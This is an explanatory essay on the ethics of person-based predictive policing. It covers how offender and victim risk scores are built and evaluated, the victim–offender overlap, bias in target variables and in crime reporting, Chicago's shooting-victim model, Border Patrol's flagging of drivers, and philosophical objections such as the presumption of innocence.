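# Predicting offenders and predicting victims: the ethics of person-based predictive policing

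## What is being forecast when police score a person for crime?

Predictive policing uses statistics about past crime to decide where, or towards whom, police should direct their attention before the next crime happens. Its most common form is the place-based forecast, which predicts where and when crime will occur without naming anyone. For example, software might use the dates and locations of recorded burglaries to mark the blocks where more are likely this week. A person-based forecast predicts that a named individual will commit a crime (an offending forecast) or be the victim of one (a victimisation forecast). Some scores combine the two, as Chicago's "party to violence" score did.

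Person-based forecasts are fairly rare. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police made this point at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), noting that the famous programmes come from big-city forces, while nearly 70 per cent of US police departments employ fewer than 25 officers. Person-based forecasts still raise sharper ethical questions than forecasts about places, because the harm from a mistake falls on one person instead of being spread among everyone who passes a street corner.

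The usual way of sorting these methods uses four categories from *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 guide for police departments by the US research institute RAND. In 2026, the R Street Institute, a US think tank, called the guide the field's foundational text.

| RAND's category | Question | Example of a method | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Where and when will crime occur? | Hot-spot map | Place-based |
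| Offenders | Who will offend? | Risk-factor score for people on parole | Offending forecast |
| Victims | Who will suffer a crime? | Search of domestic disturbance reports | Victimisation forecast |
| Perpetrators' identities | Who committed a past crime? | Matching a partial number plate to an owner | None: the crime has already happened |

Police trace a number plate to investigate a crime that has already happened, whereas they forecast who might offend or become a victim without any such crime to investigate.

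RAND's categories of offenders and victims also overlap more than a table makes it seem. RAND put domestic violence under both headings. It put forecasts of fighting between gangs under offenders, but added that the same methods can estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim. It also suggested looking for likely victims by searching criminal records for repeat offenders, since high-risk criminal behaviour endangers the person who engages in it.

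### Exposure and vulnerability

A victimisation forecast can draw on two different facts about a person, their exposure and their vulnerability. Exposure is how often someone is in places, relationships or networks where crime occurs. Vulnerability is how likely that person is to be harmed given that exposure, and how badly.

Suppose two neighbours, neither of whom has done anything wrong, use a street with a history of muggings. One tends bar and walks home along it at two in the morning, five nights a week. The other is eighty-two, has brittle bones and walks it once a month to visit a friend. The bartender's exposure is about twenty times higher, but the older woman is more vulnerable because she cannot run and a shove that would bruise the bartender could break her hip. A forecast of who will report a mugging would probably rank the bartender first, while a forecast of who will be hospitalised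 by one might rank the older woman first. A taxi home would reduce the bartender's exposure, and a walking companion would make the older woman less vulnerable.

Police usage blurs the distinction between vulnerability and exposure. RAND calls groups likely to become victims "vulnerable populations", but the method it lists for finding them is crime mapping, which measures exposure. Its other likely victims are people who live or work near dangerous places, people engaged in crime, and people with a record of domestic disturbances. Most of these are also cases of exposure, so a police score labeled "vulnerability" may measure little of it.

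### How a risk score is built

Suppose a city wants a list of the residents most likely to suffer a gunshot wound in the next year. The analysts start with arrests, crime reports, stops and gang files. Some police forces use a much wider range of data. *Pred-Pol-Pov* (Pearson, Jensen and Adey, 2024) describes a system at Avon and Somerset Constabulary in England that takes in about ten million pieces of data a day, including health and social data.

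Next the analysts choose a target variable, the recorded event that the model will learn to predict. Dangerousness cannot be recorded directly, so they use something a clerk, officer or doctor wrote down, such as an arrest or a gunshot injury. An arrest can be a poor proxy for dangerousness because it is partly a record of what the police did.

To train the model, the analysts pick a past date, say 1 January 2024, and collect what the records held about each person on that day: age, number of arrests and earlier injuries. These are the predictors. They then look up who suffered a gunshot wound during the following twelve months. A statistical procedure finds the weights on the predictors that best fit those outcomes. In logistic regression, a standard choice, the model adds up the weighted predictors to get a number z and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The analysts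 check the model on people whose data they kept out of the training.

Finally they feed in today's records, compute a probability for everyone, rank the names by it and put those above a cut-off on the list. They cannot choose the cut-off from statistics alone, because the right one depends on how many people the police can visit and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Many scoring systems are not trained on data. Parole officers in the United States have long used the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a 54-item questionnaire on which, by RAND's account, a score of 29 or more generally means the highest risk. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that ended in 2019, used a cruder points system. The sociologist Sarah Brayne told the National Academies workshop that a person got five points each for a violent crime on record, documented gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with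 a handgun, and being on parole or probation. The list was too long to use, so the department added a point for every police contact. A parolee with a handgun arrest would start at ten points and reach eighteen after eight stops. Officers were told to seek out and stop the people with the highest scores, which raised those scores further.

John Hollywood of RAND doubted at the same workshop that this sort of point scoring counts as prediction. His doubt has some merit, because a points formula without a target variable forecasts no specified event. Nothing that happens later could therefore show that a score of eighteen was too high.

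### Why most flagged people never experience the event

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 residents, 50 will be shot in the coming year. The base rate, the share of the population to whom the event happens, is 0.5 per cent. A model flags 200 residents, 20 of whom will be shot.

The other 180 flagged people were never shot, so they are false positives. The 30 injured people whom the model did not flag are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged people to whom the event happens, here 20 of 200, or 10 per cent. Recall is the share of injured people whom the model flagged, here 20 of 50, or 40 per cent.

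This would be a good model. Its flagged residents run twenty times the average risk. Yet nine in ten of them will get through the year without the injury, and the reason is the base rate. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the share of uninjured people whom the model flags (180 of 9,950, about 1.8 per cent). Then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

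When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small false positive rate, applied to almost everybody, flags more people than the model correctly identifies among the few future victims. Even if the model caught all 50 future victims with no additional false alarms, precision would rise only to 22 per cent. If the event happened to one resident in five, the original recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 85 per cent.

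Overall accuracy is a bad guide here. The model classifies 97.9 per cent of residents correctly. A model that flagged nobody would score 99.5.

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. In the same town it might go like this:

| People flagged | Of whom injured | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 100% |

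RAND warned police about a version of the bottom row. An analyst can include every future robbery in the forecast by declaring the entire city a risk area, but officers learn nothing from it.

Recall can be very low. RAND described a model by the criminologist Richard Berk that was meant to predict which people on parole or probation would kill. It could reportedly identify only about eight in 100 future killers. Chicago's first list had even lower recall, as it included three of the city's next 405 homicide victims.

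Calibration is a separate property. It measures how closely predicted risk matches the observed rate of the event. If the model gave each of the 200 flagged residents a 10 per cent risk and 20 of them were injured, it was well calibrated for the group as a whole. It could still be poorly calibrated for smaller groups within the 200. Suppose half of the flagged residents live north of the river and half south, and 15 of the injured live in the north and 5 in the south. The 10 per cent figure then understates the risk in the north and overstates it in the south.

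A calibrated forecast that gives a man a 10 per cent chance of being shot isn't wrong if he stays unharmed, since it gave him a 90 per cent chance of that. The mistake comes when someone turns the probabilities into a list and an officer treats everyone on it as certain to be involved in a shooting.

Errors are hard to count in practice because acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If police warn a man flagged as a likely shooting victim and nobody shoots him, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, developed a correction for this problem and applied it to police officers in England and Wales, who have to predict whether serious domestic abuse will recur. Even after the correction, the officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance.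 So a weak algorithm may still predict better than police do. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi compared an algorithm with gun-violence officers and police analysts at identifying the people most likely to cause serious harm in their districts, and the algorithm did clearly better.

With the same numbers, both calculations would also hold for forecasting whether a person will shoot someone rather than suffer a gunshot wound.

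### Where person-based scoring came from

Police have long known that a small share of people commit most of the serious crime in any community, and that concentrating on those repeat offenders might cut crime more than spreading attention evenly. In *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2021) describes person-based forecasting as part of a wider shift from reacting to crimes to preempting them. Susser writes that it developed separately from crime mapping and grew out of public health research that treated violence as having risk factors and patterns of spread. American Scientist's *Beyond Data-Driven Policing* compares that spread to a virus moving through a community.

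Police can use social network analysis, the study of who is connected to whom, to identify people at risk of violence. They already held the necessary data, because arrest reports list people arrested together. The US Justice Department's COPS Office has promoted the technique to local forces, with arrest records as a main source of data. RAND summarised the finding that made it attractive, from work by Andrew Papachristos, Anthony Braga and David Hureau. If A was once arrested with B, and B with C, and C then dies by homicide, A's own risk of a violent death may be orders of magnitude above normal. This example uses data about suspected offending to forecast victimhood. RAND added that how to act on such information was "very much an open question".

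Since then, the stand-alone products have mostly disappeared. According to the R Street Institute, police now pursue the same aim through broader technology, under names such as "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence".

### What police do with a forecast

Preemptive intervention means taking action towards a person because of a forecast, before the predicted event happens and without suspecting them of a specific crime. The gentlest interventions are offers of help, such as therapy, a job programme or a visit from Cure Violence, an organisation whose workers intervene with people at high risk of involvement in shootings.

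Police may also warn the person, by letter or in a home visit. Focused deterrence, which police run jointly with service providers and residents, combines a warning with support. The partners tell a high-risk person that the violence must stop, offer help, and use enforcement only as a last resort. Thomas Abt, who reviewed the evidence for the National Academies workshop, does not regard focused deterrence as predictive policing, though it too starts by identifying people at high risk of offending, victimisation or both.

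Surveillance can mean a bulletin on officers' laptops, regular observation or, for people on parole, a GPS tag. Stops are more intrusive than surveillance. In September 2026 Tim Cushing of Techdirt cited a 404 Media finding that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

Arrest is the most severe response to a forecast. A forecast alone does not normally justify one, so officers look for another ground, such as an open warrant or a breach of parole. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made repeated visits, often at night, to people an algorithm had flagged as likely offenders, and to their families. Former deputies described orders to keep pressuring the targets until they moved away or sued.

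Any step on this scale can follow either kind of forecast. For example, a likely offender may get a job offer, and a likely victim may get a patrol car outside the house.

The R Street Institute compared Pasco County's program with focused deterrence and concluded that they differed in openness, due process, and whether the person received help or only pressure, not in the underlying data. On that view, the ethics depend on the response to a prediction. Ferguson, a law professor, starts with what is being predicted, asking "Inputs predicting what?" in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a set of slides for the National Academies workshop. Ferguson holds that interventions must rest on culpable actions and that having been a victim should never be a reason for more police intrusion.

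Suppose an officer is at the door of a resident of the invented town who has a calibrated 10 per cent risk. In one version of the case this is the risk of shooting someone, and in the other it is the risk of being shot. Does it matter morally which event the police have forecast, or only what the officer does next?

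## Can the data tell future victims from future offenders?

The question assumes that police can know whether they have forecast a victim or an offender. In the invented town, each version of the resident was clearly labelled as one or the other. People in real police records are harder to sort this way, because many of the suspects also appear as victims.

People who commit violence and people who suffer it are often the same people, or know each other, a pattern criminologists call the victim–offender overlap. In a 1958 study of homicides in Philadelphia, Marvin Wolfgang found that 47 per cent of the victims had an arrest record and that the victim's own crime had often set off the killing. Wolfgang and others at the time attributed the overlap to urban poverty. Berg and Schreck (2021), in *The Meaning of the Victim–Offender Overlap for Criminological Theory and Crime Prevention*, reviewed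 the research since then and found the overlap practically everywhere, from the general population of Britain to prisons and preschools, though it is stronger in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. *Reconsidering the victim–offender overlap through a trauma-informed lens* (2026) still ranks it among the most robust findings in the field, but argues that researchers have conceived of it too narrowly.

Arrest records alone could not have established this overlap. If police watch one neighbourhood closely, they will record more of its residents as suspects and probably as victims too, so the two lists will overlap even if offending and victimisation are unrelated. Surveys avoid that problem because respondents themselves report what they have done and suffered. Using the US National Youth Survey, Janet Lauritsen and colleagues found in 1992 that self-reported delinquency was among the strongest predictors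 of suffering violence.

The reason for the overlap is less settled. Bailey, Harinam and Ariel (2020), in *Victims, offenders and victim-offender overlaps of knife crime*, describe two schools of thought. One holds that victimisation leads to offending, as when a man who has been stabbed seeks revenge. The other holds that a common cause, such as low self-control or a dangerous environment, produces both. If there is a common cause, a model that detects it will raise a person's forecast risk of both events, whichever one the analysts wanted to predict.

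Berg and Schreck conclude that very few differences between victims and offenders are consistently reliable. They mention a Swiss study that linked anxiety and depression to victimhood, and norms of masculinity to offending, but an arrest file would rarely record these traits.

The size of the overlap between victims and offenders depends on what counts as offending. In *Victim Offender Overlap*, Illinois's criminal justice research agency (ICJIA) matched 1,331 adult victims of firearm homicide, most of them from the county that includes Chicago, with state arrest records. About 80 per cent of the victims had been arrested before and 65 per cent had been arrested for a felony, but only 35 per cent had been arrested for a violent felony.

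Bailey and colleagues found a much smaller overlap in England's Thames Valley, where police recorded 6,896 victims and 7,231 offenders in four years of non-domestic knife crime. The 610 people on both lists made up 8.8 per cent of the victims. If both groups had been drawn at random from the area's 2.34 million residents, only about 21 people would have been on both. Even so, an officer who assumed that a particular knife victim was also a knife offender would be wrong about nine times in ten on these records. The comparison also leaves out every other kind of violence. *Childhood violence across distinct, overlapping, and concurrent contexts* examined the case files of 58 children killed in English knife crime and found some record of the child using violence in 34 of them.

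### Shootings among people arrested together

The overlap also includes victims and offenders who are different people but belong to the same social circle. *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (Green, Horel and Papachristos, 2017) linked two people in Chicago if police had arrested them together between 2006 and 2014. The largest connected group contained 138,163 people, of whom 9,773 were shot in those years.

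The researchers then fitted a self-exciting model, a kind of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. Each event temporarily raises the chance of further events nearby, where "nearby" here means close in the network. In outline, the risk to person i on day t is

λ<sub>i</sub>(t) = μ(t) + Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> × g(t − t<sub>j</sub>).

The first term, μ(t), is a background risk that varies with the season. The sum runs over everyone j who has been shot, where t<sub>j</sub> is the day of the shooting. The weight c<sub>ij</sub> is larger the more closely i and j are linked, and g shrinks as time passes since the shooting. A co-arrestee shot last week adds a lot to a person's risk, while a distant acquaintance shot two years ago adds almost nothing.

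The fitted model attributed 63 per cent of the shootings in the group to contagion, with an average of 125 days between the "infecting" shooting and the next. Nobody observed the contagion directly, and it is hard to distinguish from shared exposure to danger. Two friends who spend their evenings on the same dangerous corner could be shot four months apart without one shooting leading to the other.

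The model's forecasts were useful but limited. Each day the researchers picked out the 1 per cent of the group with the highest predicted risk. This 1 per cent included 4.3 per cent of the victims when the predictions used demographics alone, and 6.5 per cent when they also used contagion. Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. The economists whose Chicago model is described below point out that Green and colleagues used some arrest links that did not yet exist on the day of the forecast, and tested the model on the same data they had fitted it to.

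Ben Green told Communications of the ACM that the study modelled who was getting shot, not who was shooting. But the study linked people through arrests, so it again used records of suspected offending to predict who would become a victim. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond gun violence in Chicago. In the Thames Valley, most knife attacks were one-off events between strangers, and even attacks involving gangs were not usually tit-for-tat.

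### Target variable bias

Even if the same people tend to run both risks and the same records predict both, it matters a great deal whether analysts train a model on shooters or on victims, because police records capture committing a shooting and being shot very unequally.

Suppose two districts, Eastfield and Westfield, have 10,000 adults each, and in each district 100 of them, or 1 per cent, will shoot someone this year. Police patrol Eastfield more heavily and arrest 20 of its shooters, compared with 10 in Westfield. A model trained on arrests therefore estimates a rate of 0.2 per cent for Eastfield and 0.1 per cent for Westfield, and it scores the average Eastfield resident as twice as dangerous as the average Westfield resident.

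This is target variable bias, in which the recorded event differs from the event people care about, and differs more for one group than for another. The usual checks do not reveal it. When the analysts test their model on the following year's records, they find 20 arrests and 10 arrests again and conclude that the model is perfectly calibrated, which is true only for arrests. Ten more years of data from the same police would just make them more confident in the wrong ratio.

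Suppose they train the model to predict gunshot wounds instead. Fifty residents of each district are shot, and hospitals report every case. The arrest histories that the model uses as predictors are still skewed, so an Eastfield resident typically has two past arrests where a Westfield resident at the same risk has one. But a model that is also given each person's district can learn from the injury data that two arrests in Eastfield indicate the same risk as one in Westfield. A model can correct for skewed predictors in this way only if the outcome data are sound.

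### A model of who gets shot

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to Chicago in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*. The figures here come from their July 2024 revision. In the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and in fewer than 10 per cent of non-fatal shootings, so arrests are a very incomplete record of who shoots. Records of gunshot victims are much more complete, because most victims seek medical care and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report firearm injuries to the police. For 2018 the police counted 2,876 shooting victims, while the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group that also uses news reports, counted 2,906.

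The researchers started with 12.7 million police records from 1999 to 2019 and used names, birth dates and addresses to work out which records belonged to the same person. They included only people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months, which left 643,975 people. For each person they computed 1,411 features, including age, the number of robbery arrests in the past two years, and the number of gun arrests in the past 180 days among people linked to that person by an earlier incident.

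The researchers used a gradient boosting machine, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. They trained and tuned the model on earlier periods, then forecast who, among 327,181 people, would be shot in the 18 months from 1 April 2018. They split the data by time because testing on a random sample of people kept out of the training would have been risky. If two friends commit crimes together and only one is kept out, the model can still learn about that person from the other friend's data.

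Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 were shot, or almost 17 per cent, which is 106 times the rate for the whole city. But those 83 were only 2 per cent of Chicago's shooting victims in the period. Precision was therefore high for such a rare event, and recall was very low. A longer list of 4,244 people, chosen to match the city's total number of victims, contained 486 of them, or 11.5 per cent.

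To learn which information mattered, Heller and colleagues removed groups of features and trained the model again each time.

| Data given to the model | Future victims among the 4,244 ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Everything | 486 |
| Everything except the person's own victimisations | 484 |
| Everything except the person's own arrests | 432 |
| Everything except own arrests and network data | 383 |
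| The person's own arrests only | 446 |
| The person's own victimisations only | 273 |

Removing a person's history as a victim made almost no difference, but without their arrests the model made 54 fewer correct identifications. Arrests alone did better than all the other kinds of information combined. So even a forecast designed to find victims relies mainly on suspected offending. Poor record-keeping may be part of the reason, since 73 per cent of the general victim records lacked a date of birth, which made them hard to link to the right person. With better victim records, the second row of the table might look different.

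The model can work without police data of this depth. A simple linear regression with only ten features still found 419 future victims. The model also works without data on race. It found 501 future victims that way, and the difference from the full model's 486 is within the margin of error.

### Whom the model finds and whom it misses

Heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods could inflate the scores of Black residents. Heller and colleagues tested this by adding up the predicted probabilities within each group to get a predicted number of victims. For example, if 100 people each have a 3 per cent risk, the model predicts three victims among them. If arrests had inflated the scores of Black men, the model would have predicted more victims among them than there were.

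| Group | Victims citywide | Victims with a score | Predicted victims | People in the top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,982 | 2,211 | 2,025 | 3,868 |
| Hispanic men | 577 | 312 | 354 | 370 |
| Black women | 449 | 227 | 184 | 1 |
| Hispanic women | 88 | 35 | 32 | 0 |

The model slightly underestimated the number of Black male victims and overestimated the number of Hispanic male victims. The pattern was similar among the 4,244 people ranked highest. Black men in this group had an average predicted risk of 11.3 per cent, and 11.7 per cent of them were shot. Hispanic men had an average predicted risk of 10.8 per cent, and 8.6 per cent of them were shot, although there were few enough of them that chance could explain the gap. These results are good evidence that a sound target variable can keep biased arrest data from distorting a group's average predicted risk.

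It does not show that the model ranks individuals fairly, and Heller and colleagues do not claim it does. Suppose police patrol some blocks of Eastfield much more than others and no variable records this. The model can adjust for Eastfield as a whole, but it will still rank a man from a heavily patrolled block above a man from a less patrolled block nearby who is in equal danger.

The last column of the table shows a different problem, which is that the list of 4,244 people included only one woman, although at least 553 women were shot in Chicago during the test period. The model's estimate of women's average risk was fairly accurate. But that risk is low, so very few women clear a cut-off set for the whole city, even though women account for about 13 per cent of the victims. Heller and colleagues suggest that domestic shootings may be harder to predict from police data, but their records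 did not show which shootings were domestic. Figures from three cities published by the US reform group NICJR (2026) give the idea some support, since women and girls make up a larger share of the people involved in domestic shootings than in community ones.

The model could not score one third of the city's victims, 1,417 people, because they had too little recent contact with the police. About three quarters of Black male victims received a score, compared with roughly half or fewer in other groups. Even among victims with a score, those who made the top 4,244 were better known to the police, averaging 2.1 arrests in the previous year compared with 0.2 for the rest.

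### When victims do not report

Gunshot wounds are a better target variable than most because someone other than the victim usually reports them. Most crimes enter police records only if someone decides to report them. In the United States in 2018, victims reported 63 per cent of robberies, 38 per cent of simple assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults to the police.

Makers of predictive software have answered charges of bias by saying that they use victims' reports. PredPol, a leading seller of place-based forecasts, said that it used no arrest data. This would avoid the feedback loop in which arrests attract patrols and patrols make more arrests. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined how forecasts based on victims' reports could still go wrong when some victims are less likely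 than others to report crimes.

In a survey in Bogotá, Colombia, about 10,000 people said whether they had suffered a crime and whether they had told the police. In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent had been victims, the highest rate in the city, but only 13 per cent of those had reported it. In Kennedy the figures were 13 per cent and 28 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives about 2.3 reported victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy. Kennedy therefore looks more dangerous than Usaquén in police records, even though a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

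Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with these rates, trained a self-exciting model on the reported crimes only, and had it choose the 50 riskiest square kilometres of the city each day. Usaquén got 20.4 per cent as many predicted hot spots as it should have had, and Kennedy got 126.1 per cent. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims report, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. The same model did well everywhere when trained on all the simulated crime, reported or not.

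A natural remedy is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. When the researchers tried this, most districts received about the right number of hot spots, but the hot spots were often in the wrong places, because a single rate for a district cannot show which of its streets have the most unreported crime. Fixing that would require surveying every square separately, and few cities have survey data even for each district.

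Reporting bias does not always follow the pattern people expect. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial combination, and they note that poorer neighbourhoods do not consistently report less. Trust in the police seems to matter more. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that residents report more when they regard the police as just and legitimate, and that this belief affects reporting more than whether they think the police are effective. Modellers still often leave out such differences. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore using the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood, which it lists as a limitation.

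All of this work concerns places, but forecasts about people could have the same problem. Missing reports can leave victims with too little help, whereas the risk with arrest data is too much police attention. A model trained on reported sexual assaults would partly predict who goes to the police. Someone with good reason to avoid them would get a low score, and any protection that depended on the score would go to somebody else.

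### Does a victim score also find shooters?

VIPAR, the Vulnerability Index for Population at Risk, is a rule-based score, drawn from criminological research, that was meant to help protect future shooting victims by identifying them. It captured 25.8 per cent of future victims and 32.2 per cent of later shooting suspects, so by this measure it was better at identifying suspects than victims.

The Chicago model did the same thing. Its top 4,244 included 17.2 per cent of the later shooting victims who had a score and 27.2 per cent of the people with a score whom police later arrested for a shooting. Yet the people on that list were three times as likely to be shot as to be arrested for shooting someone:

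| Outcome within 18 months | People in the top 4,244 | Precision | Everyone with a score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 486 | 11.5% | 2,827 | 17.2% |
| Arrested for a shooting | 162 | 3.8% | 596 | 27.2% |

The two measures give opposite results because there were far fewer arrestees than victims. Both of VIPAR's percentages measure recall, so they do not show that the people it flagged were more likely to become suspects than victims.

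The suspects' figure also needs care because police can only arrest the shooters they identify, and they probably find it easier to identify people they already know. A model that relies on past arrests will pick out many of the same people, so its success at finding later suspects may reflect whom the police catch as much as who shoots. Nobody can check this against the shooters who were never caught. Because so few shootings are solved, 3.8 per cent is also not a reliable estimate of how many people on the Chicago list went on to shoot someone. The true share could be several times higher.

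Heller and colleagues therefore warn that their results don't justify treating the risk of being shot and the risk of shooting someone as interchangeable. Chicago's police had combined both risks in a single score, but Heller and colleagues trained their model to predict only the first and had no sound measure of the second. This is one reason they oppose using the model to direct proactive policing, which usually aims to restrain future offenders. They prefer voluntary services, for which a closely related model has already identified candidates.

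## What is wrong with acting against someone because a model says they may offend?

Many critics hold that police wrong people by acting against them on a forecast that they may offend, even if the forecast is well calibrated and built on fair records. Their arguments are easier to judge with a real case, such as the US Border Patrol's programme for flagging drivers.

### A programme that flags drivers

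Associated Press reporters Tau and Burke (2025) revealed in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country. Its cameras, often hidden in roadside barrels, photograph number plates. An algorithm uses each vehicle's origin, destination and route to flag unusual patterns for a person to inspect. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The agency has treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious, but the reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an unusual route.

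The officer who makes the stop gives the driver another reason, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes the broader technique, parallel construction, in which investigators hide how a case really began by creating a separate account of its origin.

In 2022 Alek Schott made an overnight business trip by car from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas. At the Border Patrol's request, deputies from Bexar County pulled him over, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The stated reason for the stop was that he had drifted over a lane line, but dashcam footage showed that he had not, according to *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. In September 2026 a federal jury found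 the county liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop came from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore leaves open what police may do when a flagged driver has broken a minor traffic rule.

The Border Patrol also uses financial data. In May 2026 one of its analysts told the Montana Highway Patrol that Kyle Olson's financial activity resembled that of drug traffickers. The analyst had also looked at Olson's arrest history. A sergeant stopped Olson, citing an obstructed number plate, and the authorities charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. Olson had brought the cannabis from his job at a licensed farm in California, according to The New Republic's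 *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. Finding the cannabis does not show that the police had good grounds for the stop, because those grounds depend on what they knew beforehand. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), says it follows the law and privacy protections, but it will not say which financial activity it monitors.

When the agency flags a car, it is mostly guessing that the driver is carrying drugs, cash or people now, whereas an offending forecast concerns a crime that nobody has committed yet. In both cases, though, police act without evidence that this particular person has done anything wrong. The programme is in one way easier to defend, because a search can show within the hour that a car contains no drugs, but police have no similar way to rule out that a man will shoot someone next spring.

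### The presumption of innocence

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. The state must treat people as innocent until it has proved them guilty.
2. Police who stop, watch or warn someone because of a forecast treat that person as a probable criminal.
3. A forecast proves no crime, so these police fail to treat the person as innocent.

If the first premise is a statement of law, it is too narrow to support the conclusion. Susser notes that US law formally requires the presumption of innocence only in court, once the state has charged someone. A detective who questions a suspect therefore does not breach it.

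Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle defended a wider, moral version of the presumption of innocence in 2013, and Susser adopts it. Kerr and Earle see the presumption as one of several values, along with due process and privacy, that limit what others may assume about a person. They are concerned with predictions used to anticipate and constrain people's behaviour. Susser argues that once an algorithm has flagged someone, police are allowed to make assumptions about that person that they are not allowed to make about anyone else.

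Those assumptions can affect how an encounter goes. A product called Beware gave emergency responders a green, yellow or red rating of how dangerous a person was, using crime data, social media and data from commercial brokers. Ferguson, the law professor who wants interventions to rest on culpable actions, argues that such ratings make officers perceive more danger and act more aggressively.

A stop in September 2025 came close to reversing the presumption of innocence. An officer pulled over Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip, and asked her to prove that she had been in New Orleans, where the cameras had not recorded her car. After she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, he relaxed and told her that her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns", but no one named a crime. The officer said he was from the FBI, though Stanley thinks the Border Patrol programme may have been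 behind the stop.

The best objection to the moral version of the presumption of innocence is that, taken strictly, it would forbid ordinary police work. Detectives act on suspicion long before they have proof, and many of the people they question turn out to have done nothing. So anyone who defends the moral version has to say what sort of evidence police need for each kind of action.

In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) objects to police using the output of an AI system in place of evidence. In one of his examples, a US immigration officer testified that a raid had followed a lead from a program called ELITE, and that he did not know what data its recommendations were based on. An officer in that position cannot explain to a judge, or to the person the police visited, why they came. This is a good objection to scores that nobody can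 explain. It has less force when an officer can state the grounds for a score and a court can check them, and hardly any when the police do something as mild as sending a letter offering a job interview.

### The right to be judged as an individual

Knowing the grounds for a score may not satisfy someone who thinks they are the wrong kind of grounds:

1. People have a right to have the state judge them by their own conduct and character.
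2. A risk score measures how closely a person resembles people who offended in the past.
3. Police who act on the score therefore judge the person by what other people did.

Many people drive from Wisconsin to Michigan and back, but in April 2025 police singled out one Wisconsin man for a stop because he had been making that trip and marijuana is legal in Michigan.

According to Susser, Frederick Schauer replies that all judgement involves generalising. An officer who sees a car weaving at two in the morning suspects that the driver is drunk because weaving drivers often are. If a right to individual judgement ruled out every inference from other people's behaviour, it would rule out this one too. Schauer still thinks racial profiling is usually wrong, but because the correlations it relies on are mostly false.

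His reply also weakens the contrast between models and people. The Chicago shooting model used 1,411 facts about each person, while an officer's hunch may rest on two or three. If judging people individually means considering more facts about them, the model's predictions are more individual than the officer's hunches.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that using race as a proxy for criminality would be unfair even if the two were correlated. Past discrimination is probably an important cause of any difference in crime rates between races, so police who use the difference to justify extra stops further burden people whom discrimination has already harmed. Adam Hosein also objects that such profiling contributes to a sense among targeted minorities that they have inferior political status.

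Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because other variables can contain the same information. That may be why the Chicago model did about as well without data on race.

Lippert-Rasmussen's reasoning also seems to apply beyond race. If discrimination helped to cause a neighbourhood's unemployment, or left its young men with arrest records that their peers elsewhere avoided, it seems unfair to then use those facts against the people who live there. Police who act on a man's own conviction for armed robbery are still generalising, but from something he did. This supports a rule like Ferguson's over any system that scores people for their age, address or friends.

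Such a rule would make predictions less accurate, though perhaps not by much. In Chicago, the model given only a person's own arrests found about 8 per cent fewer future shooting victims than the full model. This figure is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a forecast of offending would lose under the rule, because the models predicted who would be shot and an arrest does not prove a culpable act.

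### Respect for agency

Susser has a further objection that would apply even if every predictor were fair. It takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Moral persons can act in ways that nobody predicted.
2. Police who intervene punitively on a forecast are either sure that the person will offend, or think that the benefits of guessing right outweigh the costs of guessing wrong.
3. If they are sure, they treat the person as an automaton.
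4. If they are weighing costs and benefits, they put the person's interests below other people's and so use the person as an instrument.
5. Either way, they fail to respect the person as a moral subject.

Few police who understand their model could be sure that someone it flags will offend, because most of the people it flags will not. The argument against acting on its predictions therefore depends mainly on the claim that police use flagged people for the benefit of others.

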